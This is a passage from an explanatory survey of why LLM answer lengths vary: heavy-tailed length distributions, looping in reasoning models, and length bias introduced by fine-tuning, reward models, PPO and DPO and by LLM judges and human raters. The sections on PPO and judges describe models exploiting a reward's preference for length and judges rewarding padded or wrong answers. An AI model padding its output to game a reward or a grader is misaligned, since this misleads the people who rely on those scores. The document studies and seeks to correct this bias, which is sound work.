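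The larger experiment is still useful for the shape of the tail, since 100 answers per prompt show much more of it than 10 or 16. The best fit was the log-t distribution, in which the logarithm of the length follows Student's t, a bell curve with heavier ends. It passed a standard test of fit on 93% of prompts, compared with 60% for the log-normal, 19% for the Weibull and 11% for the exponential. (The generalized extreme value distribution was not among the candidates.)

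If the end token had the same probability at every step, lengths would follow an exponential curve almost exactly, but they don't. *Scheduling LLM Inference* proposes that early random choices fix each answer's rate of ending, which is low for a detailed explanation and high for a brief reply. Suppose 90% of the answers to a prompt end with probability 1/100 at each token, and the other 10% with probability 1/1,000. The average length is 190 tokens, and 3.7% of answers exceed 1,000. If all answers had the same rate and the same average length, only 0.5% would exceed 1,000.

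With a continuous range of rates $p$, the share of answers longer than $n$ tokens is the average of $(1-p)^n$. For large $n$ only the rates near zero matter, and there $(1-p)^n$ is close to $e^{-np}$. If the density of rates near zero behaves like $c\,p^{\alpha-1}$, then

$$P(L>n)\approx\int_0^\infty c\,p^{\alpha-1}e^{-np}\,dp=\frac{c\,\Gamma(\alpha)}{n^{\alpha}},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, a constant here. This is a power law, the same kind of tail as the curve fitted to GPT-4o. The argument explains why a heavy tail is likely, but not why the log-t in particular fits so well, because the log-t's tail is heavier than any power law. It is so heavy that its mean is infinite unless a generation cap cuts it off.

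### Loops at low temperature

Temperature matters much more for models that write out long reasoning, and lowering it can make their answers longer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open reasoning models problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest. They sampled 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, capped each answer at 30,000 tokens, and counted an answer as looping if a 30-word sequence appeared in it at least 20 times.

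At temperature 0, the Qwen models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of answers at 1.5 billion parameters, 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B, the larger model that had supplied its training examples, looped in 4%. Looping was more common on harder problems, with OpenThinker3-1.5B looping on 51% of the hardest and 13% of the easiest. Some ordinary instruction-tuned models, including Phi-4, barely looped on the same problems, but Phi-4's reasoning version looped in 43% of answers.

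If loops usually last until the cap, even the 1.5B Qwen's median at temperature 0 mainly reflects the experimenter's choice of 30,000 tokens.

Pipis and colleagues trace the loops to what small models fail to learn. Suppose that at some point in the training examples, the author takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. A model that has not learned which of five possible steps is right will give each of them a 14% probability. Restating the fact, at 30%, is then the most likely choice, so at temperature 0 the model makes it every time. At temperature 1, the chance of five restatements in a row is about 0.2%. Loops also reinforce themselves, because the longer a model repeats text, the higher the probability it gives to that text.

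A higher temperature breaks the loop without supplying the missing knowledge. In an artificial path-finding task built to test this explanation, a small model at temperature 1 still wrote 2.7 times as much as a perfect learner would have. In the real models, looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures, but the OpenThinker3 models still wrote substantially longer answers than QwQ-32B.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, partly to avoid loops. Much higher temperatures cause a different failure. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B on about 20 school arithmetic problems. With reasoning on, the model looped at low temperatures, and at 1.3 it produced broken phrases and stray characters from other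 scripts. With reasoning off, it never looped and solved 42–48% of the problems at every temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, but only 18% at 1.3. France and Albinsson also saw degenerate output at very high temperatures in their pretests.

There is less evidence on how such breakdowns change length. The best evidence is indirect and comes from *Scheduling LLM Inference*, which tested software that uses predicted answer lengths to decide which request to serve first. The predictors were trained on answers generated at a temperature of 0.7. Under a heavy load, one standard method had an average delay of 1.95 seconds per token at that temperature, 2.02 at 1.0, 2.59 at 1.3 and 4.42 at 1.6. Llama-3-8B's lengths therefore probably changed little up to 1.0 and became much harder to predict above 1.3.

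## Why do model families write at different lengths?

After general training on text, a language model can continue a document, but it has no consistent answer length. Developers establish one by training the model first on example answers and then on preferences between answers. Their choices at both stages can make its answers longer or shorter, and system prompts and settings change the length again after training.

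### Example answers set a starting length

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on prompts paired with example answers, which raises the probability of every token in those answers, including the end token. If the examples usually stop after two sentences, the model becomes likely to stop after two sentences as well.

Fine-tuning can change how long a model's answers are. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered trivia questions in an average of 7.07 tokens, with a standard deviation of 4.30. After light fine-tuning on the task, the mean fell to 4.66 and the standard deviation to 1.61. The real drop may be larger, because the longest answers before fine-tuning had exactly 20 tokens, which looks like a generation cap. Putting a few short example answers in the prompt instead of fine-tuning lowered the mean to 5.89 but left the spread as wide as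 it was originally. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to write to a requested length. In *Controlled Diversity* (2025), one pass through the training examples cut the average deviation from the requested length from 108% to 7.6%.

But training a model on short answers does not always make its own answers shorter. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, a wordy small model, on human-written answers from two collections, and the model's answers became about 25% longer relative to the human ones. The paper suggests that there was too little fine-tuning to override what the model learned in general training, or that the fine-tuning damaged its ability to stop. The second explanation is more plausible, since the first could explain why the answers stayed the same length but not why they grew.

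The training objective also affects response length. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) compared several objectives on the same examples. On one mathematics dataset, the standard objective produced the longest answers and much lower accuracy than the others, while the paper's own objective produced shorter answers and the highest accuracy.

Developers also have a reason to fine-tune on long examples. In *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024), a Mistral model fine-tuned on the 1,000 longest examples from a collection of a million scored up to 6.97 on MT-Bench, against 7.22 for a model fine-tuned on the full collection. An LLM grades MT-Bench, so part of that score may reflect the length of the answers rather than their quality.

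### Reward models pick up a preference for length

In the next stage, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. They often use these pairs to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$. The training fits the scores so that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}.$$

Longer answers win somewhat more than half of these comparisons. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) checked three data sets then in wide use. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, where people compared answers to open-ended questions; 59.6% in Stack, where upvotes on technical answers supplied the labels; and 63.1% in RLCD, where a language model was prompted to write better and worse replies. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise describes the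 length bias in human preferences as consistent but modest.

Reward models turn this modest tendency into a strong one. When Singhal and colleagues scored eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and reward was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The WebGPT reward model matched the human label on 61.5% of pairs, only about six points better than always picking the longer answer. The reward models learned little from most of their training pairs. On the pairs they scored confidently, they mostly favored the longer answer, including on those they got wrong.

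Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the prompt matters to a reward model in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*. They trained six reward models on human preferences, then replaced every prompt in the test set with the words "empty prompt". Accuracy barely changed, and each model still favored the same answer in at least 88% of pairs. They also had GPT-4o rewrite the test pairs so that the better answer was longer in half of them and shorter in the other half. A reward model that scored only length would get 50% on that set. The six models averaged 58%, compared with 60% on the original pairs. They had therefore learned something besides length, but little of it depended on the prompt.

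### What happened when length was the only reward

Singhal and colleagues then measured how such reward models affect the models trained with them. They trained fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. The model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

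Answers became longer on all three data sets. To find out how much of the rise in reward came from length, they sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bucket. The gain that does not come from length is

$$\sum_b w_b\left(\bar R_b^{\text{after}}-\bar R_b^{\text{before}}\right),$$

where $\bar R_b$ is the average reward in bucket $b$ and $w_b$ is the share of answers that fall in it. If PPO only moved answers into longer buckets, this sum would be zero.

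In a second experiment they discarded the reward model and rewarded length alone:

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L}-1\right|.$$

The reward is highest when an answer reaches the target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Language models simulating human raters then compared the resulting answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts per data set.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
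|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens, starting model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens, ordinary PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not from length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Mean tokens, length-only reward | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight starting answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Rewarding length alone worked about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences. The 2% for WebGPT is imprecise because few answers before and after PPO had similar lengths. A stronger penalty on drift kept the lengths closer together, and the share was then 15%, which is still small. Stack's starting answers were already near the length limit, so PPO could gain less by lengthening them.

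A preference for long answers among the simulated raters could explain at most part of the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Removing the penalty on drift lowered the length-only model's win rate to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty rules out repetition and other easy ways to fill space, so the model has to add description to reach the target length.

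None of the fixes for length bias worked on all three data sets. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward stopped PPO from learning on two of them. Another fix was to discard pairs of answers from the training data until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, this gave answers of 148 tokens, which were shorter than the starting model's and beat ordinary PPO's in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, it left the reward model barely better than chance, and on RLCD, the correlation between length and reward stayed at 0.62.

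### Direct preference optimization can favor length too

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It treats the change in an answer's probability as its reward. Since an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the logarithm turns this reward into a sum over the answer's $n$ tokens:

$$r(y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}.$$

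Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ a constant. DPO widens the gap in $r$ between the preferred and rejected answers. Suppose training makes every token of a preferred answer 1% more probable. Each token then adds $\beta \log 1.01$, or about $0.01\beta$, to $r$, so $r$ rises by about $1.0\beta$ for a 100-token answer and $2.0\beta$ for a 200-token answer.

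Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) adds up the log probabilities of an answer's tokens, so it also gives extra weight to long rejected answers, which pushes models toward shorter answers. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* that this does not cancel the push toward length from long preferred answers, because making a long rejected answer less probable does not by itself make short answers more probable. They also derive that the training loss is more sensitive to the preferred answer's probability than to the rejected one's whenever the preferred answer is less probable, as a longer answer usually is. That derivation is less convincing because it holds for raw probabilities, while DPO uses log probabilities, and the loss is equally sensitive to the log probabilities of both answers.

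This lengthening is well documented. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two sets of human preferences. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for rejected ones in the first set, and 37.9 against 35.2 in the second. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data, a far larger difference than the one between preferred and rejected answers.

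Both papers propose a correction. Park and colleagues add a term to the loss so that a pair changes the model less if the preferred answer is longer. Liu and colleagues give less weight to the longer answer's extra tokens. With a weight of one half, a 200-token answer paired with a 100-token answer counts as if it had 150 tokens. Their models wrote 10–40% less than models trained with ordinary DPO.

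### Later corrections

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) correct the scores of a finished reward model without retraining it. For each answer, they estimate the average reward for answers of about the same length and subtract it from the answer's score. Suppose a 1,500-character answer scores 5.0 and answers of about that length average 4.6, so its corrected score is 0.4. A 600-character answer scores 4.7 and answers of about that length average 4.0, so its corrected score is 0.7. The shorter answer now ranks higher.

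Across 33 reward models, the best version of this method raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test of answer pairs with known winners, by an average of 3.11 points, compared with 2.18 for a flat penalty per character. The method assumes that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. When longer answers are better, it also removes some of the reward they earned for quality, so Huang and colleagues offer a setting that removes only part of the estimated bias.

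Cai and colleagues (ICLR 2026) change the comparisons that the reward model learns from. An ordinary pair has one prompt and two answers. They add pairs with one answer and two prompts, one of which includes a length limit. A 200-word answer, for example, should score lower when the prompt sets a 150-word maximum than when it sets no limit. In other pairs, the answer meets the limit and should score higher with the prompt that includes it. Because the answer is the same on both sides, its length alone cannot decide the comparison, and the reward model has to relate length to the prompt's instructions.

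Accuracy on the test set with balanced lengths rose from 54–61% to 70–73%. PPO training with the new reward models produced answers 54% shorter than PPO training with ordinary ones. ODIN, an older correction, shortened answers by 44–49% but had lower win rates. The new method roughly doubles the number of training pairs, and Cai and colleagues tested it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Even its PPO models won slightly less than half of their comparisons with the models they started from, though ties may account for some of that.

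Researchers disagree about how far to correct reward models for length bias. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a correction but leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length, since people often want detail and sometimes ask for it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes earlier findings that corrections often overshoot and make the trained model worse. Its narrower target is that extra length alone should never make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a right one. Mathematics questions suit this test because a correct answer can be short or long. This goal is more defensible than making reward unrelated to length, since it still allows a higher reward for an answer that is longer because it is more complete.

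### From training choices to family differences

Developers publish too little about their commercial models for anyone to trace a family's typical length to one decision. The best evidence comes from open models, where researchers can change one choice and hold the rest fixed. Huang and colleagues used DPO to train two models on response pairs ranked by one of two reward models, with three ways of scoring. The table gives the average answer length in characters on AlpacaEval's prompts.

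| Model and reward model | Before DPO | Original rewards | Penalty per character | Calibrated rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 1,967 | 2,404 | 1,989 | 1,867 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 1,967 | 2,438 | 1,996 | 1,858 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 1,521 | 2,365 | 1,491 | 1,798 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 1,521 | 2,106 | 1,426 | 1,780 |

Before this training, Llama wrote 29% more than Gemma. After training with the FsfairX reward model, the gap was 2% under the original rewards, 33% under the penalty and 4% under the calibrated rewards. If one developer trained Gemma with the penalty and another trained Llama with the original rewards, their models' responses would differ in length by 61%.

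The choice of reward model can determine whether training favors longer or shorter answers. Most of the 33 reward models scored longer answers higher, but some favored shorter ones.

Answer length after preference training also depends on the starting model. Cai and colleagues ran ordinary DPO with the same preference data on two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one instruction-tuned by the developer and one they had fine-tuned themselves. Their own version ended up writing about twice as much. The starting model also changes the effect of length corrections. Park and colleagues' length term shortened answers by 10% with the developer's version and lengthened them by 13% with the version Cai and colleagues had fine-tuned.

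These results help explain how GLM's excess length on YapBench could fall so sharply in two releases. A developer can make a change like that by training with different examples, preferences or rewards, without a new architecture. It is unknown which of these GLM's developer changed.

### Prompts, settings and interfaces

The same trained model can also write at very different lengths depending on how it is run. Developers usually put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before each conversation, and the effect of an instruction depends on the model. In *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), adding an instruction to think first cut Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average output on a set of mathematics problems from 3,570 tokens to 918, but raised Llama 3.1 8B's from 129 to 4,178. Runaway answers probably inflate the larger averages, but the opposite directions show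 that giving all models the same prompt does not make the comparison fair.

Many current models also have settings that affect length. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* announced a verbosity setting with the values low, medium and high. According to OpenAI's help pages, medium is the default, and the setting affects the level of detail but doesn't limit length. A separate setting caps the number of tokens, but no setting guarantees a minimum. A user on OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, reports that the model receives the verbosity value as a line of hidden text that rates the desired wordiness from 1 to 10. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but if it is right, the setting is an extra instruction in the prompt.

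Anthropic's effort setting applies to all the tokens in a response, so it can change the visible answer as well as the reasoning. The default is high for most Claude models but medium for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. A comparison of Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 at their default settings is therefore also a comparison of two effort levels. The Claude app has its own effort menu, with a default for each model.

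The choice between a company's website and its programming interface (API) can matter more than the choice of model. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 statements and questions on sensitive subjects to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash through both routes during one week in October 2025. They started a new conversation for each one and put the same instruction before it.

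| | API, mean characters | Website, mean characters |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 1,389 | 2,752 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,333 | 1,746 |

ChatGPT's answers were 98% longer on the website than through the API, while Gemini's were 34% longer through the API. Stricter moderation is unlikely to be the main cause, because the raters mostly found the website answers more heavily moderated for both products, but only ChatGPT's were longer there. Lipphardt and colleagues suspect different generation settings, which they could not inspect. The shared instruction may also have contributed, since it was a system prompt in the API and part of the user's message on the website. All of the prompts were on subjects such as religion, hate speech and crime, so the gaps could differ for everyday requests.

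Response length depends on both the model and its configuration, which includes the system prompt, settings and interface. On these 100 prompts, Gemini wrote 68% more than ChatGPT through the API, but ChatGPT wrote 58% more than Gemini on the web.

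## Do judges and human raters mistake longer answers for better ones?

Suppose a judge preferred ChatGPT's website answers over its much shorter API answers to the same 100 prompts. The website answers might contain more useful information, or the judge might favor length itself. Comparing ordinary answers rarely shows which explanation is right, because longer answers usually contain more information.

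*JudgmentBench* (2026) is an extreme example of length and quality rising together. It generated answers at several intended levels of quality, and in 99.3% of the comparisons shown to human annotators, the answer meant to be better was also longer. The annotators picked the better answer 66.9% of the time, so a program that always chose the longer one would have scored far higher than they did.

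To tell the explanations apart, researchers need pairs of answers in which length and content vary separately. *Judging the Judges* (2026) includes 50 "expansion pairs", in which the longer answer elaborates on the shorter one without adding facts, and "truncation pairs", in which the longer answer is more complete. The two explanations make different predictions only for the expansion pairs.

| What the judge responds to | Expansion pairs | Truncation pairs |
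|---|---|---|
| Length only | Prefers the longer answer | Prefers the longer answer |
| Quality only | Ties, or slightly prefers the shorter answer | Prefers the longer answer |
| Neither | No preference | Picks at random |

Three judges, listed as Pro, Llama and Flash, all preferred the expansions, with scores of +0.40, +0.44 and +0.24, where zero means no preference. They picked the complete answer in 100%, 88% and 100% of the truncation pairs. The paper interprets these results as a bias toward length combined with some ability to recognize quality. The truncation results alone do not show that ability, since a judge that responds only to length would also pick the complete answers.

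A longer answer that adds no new facts can still help a reader who needs a step spelled out, so preferring it is not always a mistake. *BabelJudge* (2026) avoids this problem by padding answers with repeated sentences, which don't help any reader. But repetition is easy to notice, and a judge that rejects it might still reward padding that reads well.

### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges prefer longer answers mainly because they contain more information. They assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$ has two parts:

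$$Q(z\mid x)\propto D(z\mid x)+H(z\mid x).$$

The first part, $D$, is desirability, the probability that the judge finds the answer acceptable. It covers correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and by definition it does not depend on length. The second part, $H$, is information mass, the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it as conditional entropy, which usually rises with length.

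The researchers tested the idea on AlpacaEval's instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the baseline. One experiment changed desirability while keeping information mass roughly constant. Answers that GPT-4 wrote to be biased, contradictory, illogical, toxic or rambling all won well under half of their comparisons with its ordinary answers, while answers written to be especially logical won more than half. In another experiment, the researchers pasted the same answer three times, which tripled its length without adding information. These answers won less than half of the time, so GPT-4 was not simply choosing the longer answer.

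In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues varied information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers. The concise answers won 16.0% of comparisons and the detailed ones 65.8%. The team also had GPT-4 write answers in five length ranges.

| Requested words | Mean words | Information mass | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
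| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

The win rate rises with information mass through the first four rows, then falls even as information mass keeps rising. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, because very long answers can become less consistent.

The experiments show that content and length-related information both matter to GPT-4, but not which explanation is right. Length and information increase together in the second experiment and in the table, so either could be responsible. Only the pasted answers are longer without being more informative, and they lost because they were blatantly repetitive. GPT-4 might still reward fluent padding.

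The split is also hard to refute, because Hu and colleagues did not measure desirability separately in the longest answers and so could explain any fall in the win rate as a loss of desirability. Entropy is not the same as usefulness, since the rambling answers had about as much information mass as the ordinary ones, but much of it was irrelevant to the question.

The result also depends on the judge. Llama-3-70B behaved much like GPT-4, but Llama-3-8B gave the pasted answers a significantly higher win rate. The pasted text contained nothing new, so the smaller model was rewarding length itself.

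*The Unreliable Judges* (2026) describes another way to remove the useful information: pairing answers with the wrong questions. LLM judges still gave high scores to long answers, but not to short ones. This is strong evidence that judges reward length itself. A long answer might happen to cover part of another question on a similar subject, but that is unlikely to explain why the scores stayed high.

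Judges may also prefer a more informative answer when it is wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images. In one benchmark, the more informative answer was incorrect in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised the share of such pairs to 50%, the judges' accuracy fell to just above chance. A judge that always picked the more informative answer would score 68% before the change and 50% after it, close to the judges' actual accuracy.

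### What doubling the length is worth to medical judges

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* gives the most detailed estimate for recent models. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked in their work. Each model ranked all eight answers to every question and scored them from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. The judges saw the answers in random order and did not see which model wrote each answer.

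The models also played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, which the same judges rated after two, four, six and eight turns. The table shows the improvement associated with doubling an answer's length.

| What the judges rated | Places gained in the ranking | Rubric points gained |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to single questions | 1.31 | 0.59 |
| Consultations, 2 turns | 1.66 | 0.68 |
| Consultations, 4 turns | 2.83 | 1.15 |
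| Consultations, 6 turns | 3.00 | 1.23 |
| Consultations, 8 turns | 2.70 | 1.15 |

A gain of 1.31 places is large. On the single questions, the models ranked second and sixth overall were only 1.25 places apart on average.

The analysis compares scores that the same judge gave to answers to the same question, so neither easy questions nor generous judges can explain the result. It also adjusts for each answer's position in the list and for the model that wrote it. Without the adjustment for model, an effect of ability could be mistaken for an effect of length if the best models also wrote the longest answers.

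After these adjustments, an answer that is unusually long for its model also ranks unusually high, but the study doesn't establish why. The model may have known more about that question and covered more treatments or risks, which ought to raise its score because completeness is one of the five criteria. It may also have padded its answer. The consultations fit either explanation, because a doctor who writes more per turn can ask more questions or merely repeat more advice.

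Each model answered each question only once. Several answers per question from the same model would allow a closer comparison, though even those could differ in content. The study's physician review was also unfinished, so there is no expert standard for checking the judges' preference.

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) does have such a standard. Six clinicians and five LLM judges rated the same answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. The table shows how much the odds of a higher rating rose when an answer was one standard deviation longer. The last column gives the resulting probability for an answer that would otherwise have had a 50% chance of the higher rating.

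| Rater | Odds multiplied by | Chance of the higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 1.11 | 53% |
| Clinicians | 1.20 | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 1.20 | 55% |
| GPT-OSS | 1.98 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.57 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.38 | 77% |

All the raters saw the same answers, so differences in content cannot explain why Gemini favored length so much more than the clinicians did. Either Gemini rewards length itself or it gives more weight to comprehensiveness than the clinicians do. Williams and colleagues lean toward comprehensiveness. Every judge except GPT-5 was more lenient than the clinicians about irrelevant content, but the judges were not similarly lenient about omissions. Such a judge will favor longer answers even without rewarding length itself, because added material can raise the score and rarely lowers it.

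The clinicians' figure may slightly understate how much length is worth. Other clinicians wrote some of the answers, and the human raters strongly preferred those. If those answers were shorter than the models' answers, that preference would have hidden some of the value of length.

### Why some studies find almost no effect

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report that the bias toward longer answers has nearly disappeared. They tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was no higher than 0.011 for any judge.

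These figures are suspiciously uniform. With 2,391 comparisons, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.02, so chance alone should scatter the estimates more widely than the reported range of 0.0004 to 0.0103. The judges rated the same pairs, which would narrow the spread, but probably not by that much. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders. If the analysis reversed the verdicts without reversing the length differences, any preference for length would cancel out, which could explain the uniformity.

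Even a correctly calculated correlation would be a weak test of length bias. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) found a correlation of only 0.091 between length and Llama-3-8B's scores for 300 answers. The answers averaged 130 characters and came from a very small model. Llama-3-8B is also the judge that favored text pasted three times in Hu and colleagues' experiment, so a judge can have a clear bias toward padding that barely shows in a particular set of answers. *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* also reports weak correlations and notes that its analysis did not isolate length.

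Newer judges are plausibly less biased toward length than older ones. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and successive releases of MiniMax's M2 on four data sets. Stronger judges were less biased toward length, but the bias did not disappear.

A judge's disagreements with people can mislead in the opposite direction. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports 419 cases in which GPT-4o disagreed with human raters about answers to open-ended questions. In 248 of them (59%), GPT-4o chose the longer answer and people chose the shorter one. This doesn't establish a bias toward longer answers, because a judge making random errors would produce the same figure if people had preferred the shorter answer in 59% of all pairs. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* uses a better measure, subtracting the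 judge's accuracy when the shorter answer is correct from its accuracy when the longer one is correct.

### Accuracy on very long outputs

Most of these comparisons involve answers of a few hundred words. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested judges on outputs averaging 9,250 tokens, with human experts as the standard. They divided each of six data sets into four equal groups by length and measured how often four strong judges agreed with the experts in each group.

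| Data set | Accuracy as outputs get longer |
|---|---|
| RealDeepResearch (research reports) | Generally falls |
| SurGE (scientific surveys) | Generally falls |
| VerifyBench (chains of reasoning) | Generally falls |
| DeepResearch Bench (research reports) | Highest in the second-shortest group |
| WritingPreferenceBench (creative writing) | Does not fall, and rises for some judges |
| MA (medical reviews) | No clear pattern |

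Length alone does not determine how hard an output is to judge, since even the two collections of research reports have different patterns. The groups may also differ in subject, language or the model that wrote the outputs, so a fall in accuracy may not be an effect of length.

A judge could be less accurate on long outputs because it loses track of details, not because it prefers them. Chen and colleagues sorted pairs by the average length of the two outputs, so their results do not show whether the longer one tends to win.

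Two examples from Chen and colleagues show a judge, Qwen3-Max, giving too much credit for coverage. In the first, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens, with long passages of general software instructions and only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. In the second, a 14,000-token answer mainly described the wrong streaming technology, and Qwen3-Max scored it 8.85 against a human score of 5.37. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate failures, so the cases do not show how common such errors are.

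### How reliable are human raters?

People also tend to choose longer answers, although the studies above often treat human preferences as the standard. In the experiment with concise and detailed prompts, Hu and colleagues asked 25 people with expertise in language models to compare the same answers that GPT-4 judged. The table gives win rates against AlpacaEval's baseline.

| Answers | GPT-4 as judge | Human raters |
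|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 16.0% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4, detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% |
| Llama-3-70B, concise | 11.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3-70B, detailed | 50.8% | 46.1% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, concise | 13.2% | 9.2% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, detailed | 42.7% | 45.5% |

Asking for detail instead of brevity raised all three models' win rates by 36 to 51 percentage points when humans judged the answers, slightly more than when GPT-4 did. This is the best argument for leaving length in the score, because users may want detail and a judge that ignored it would misrepresent their preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gives an example from reward models, where two methods of reducing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which people prefer the longer answer.

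But wanting detail justifies rewarding length only if the preference for longer answers disappears when the extra words add no information. These votes cannot be used to test that, because the detailed answers contained both more information and more words. The prompt also matters, because extra detail is of little use in answering the factual questions that Borisov and colleagues included in YapBench.

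*JudgmentBench* tried to separate length from quality in human ratings. Twelve annotators made 300 further judgments on pairs they had already judged, with the weaker answer rewritten to be longer. The paper cautions that this does not isolate length bias, because the rewritten answers may also contain more useful analysis.

Other evidence suggests that people reward length itself less than many LLM judges do. In *The Unreliable Judges*, length correlated with the scores from LLM judges but not with those from 71 human experts. The clinicians in Rwanda only slightly preferred longer answers. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray*, preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%.

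People can still miss errors, and length may affect how often they do. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking questions, each with an explanation and a conclusion from GPT-5, and asked them whether the model was right. In seven cases, the researchers made the conclusion wrong but left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could notice the contradiction. The table gives the estimated chance of a correct verdict, with 95% confidence intervals.

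| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Model right | 71% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 79% (54–93%) |

When the model was wrong, participants did worse than chance on short and long explanations because they tended to accept its conclusion. Medium-length explanations seem to have helped, but the evidence is weak. The seven wrong conclusions were spread across three length groups, so each estimate rests on only about two or three questions, which may have differed in difficulty. Even the long explanations had at most 150 words. The study is stronger evidence that people miss errors than that medium-length explanations help them find errors.

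This limits the use of human preference as a standard for judges. If the estimates are right, people accept about 69% of wrong answers with long explanations. A judge that rejected every such answer would agree with people only 31% of the time, while one that accepted them all would agree 69% of the time, so developers who chose the judge that agreed more often with people would pick the worse one.

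*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared models' answers to clinical cases. The preferred answers were systematically longer than the rejected ones, but the models whose answers were preferred more often tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria.

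## How can scores be adjusted for length, and what does the adjustment assume?

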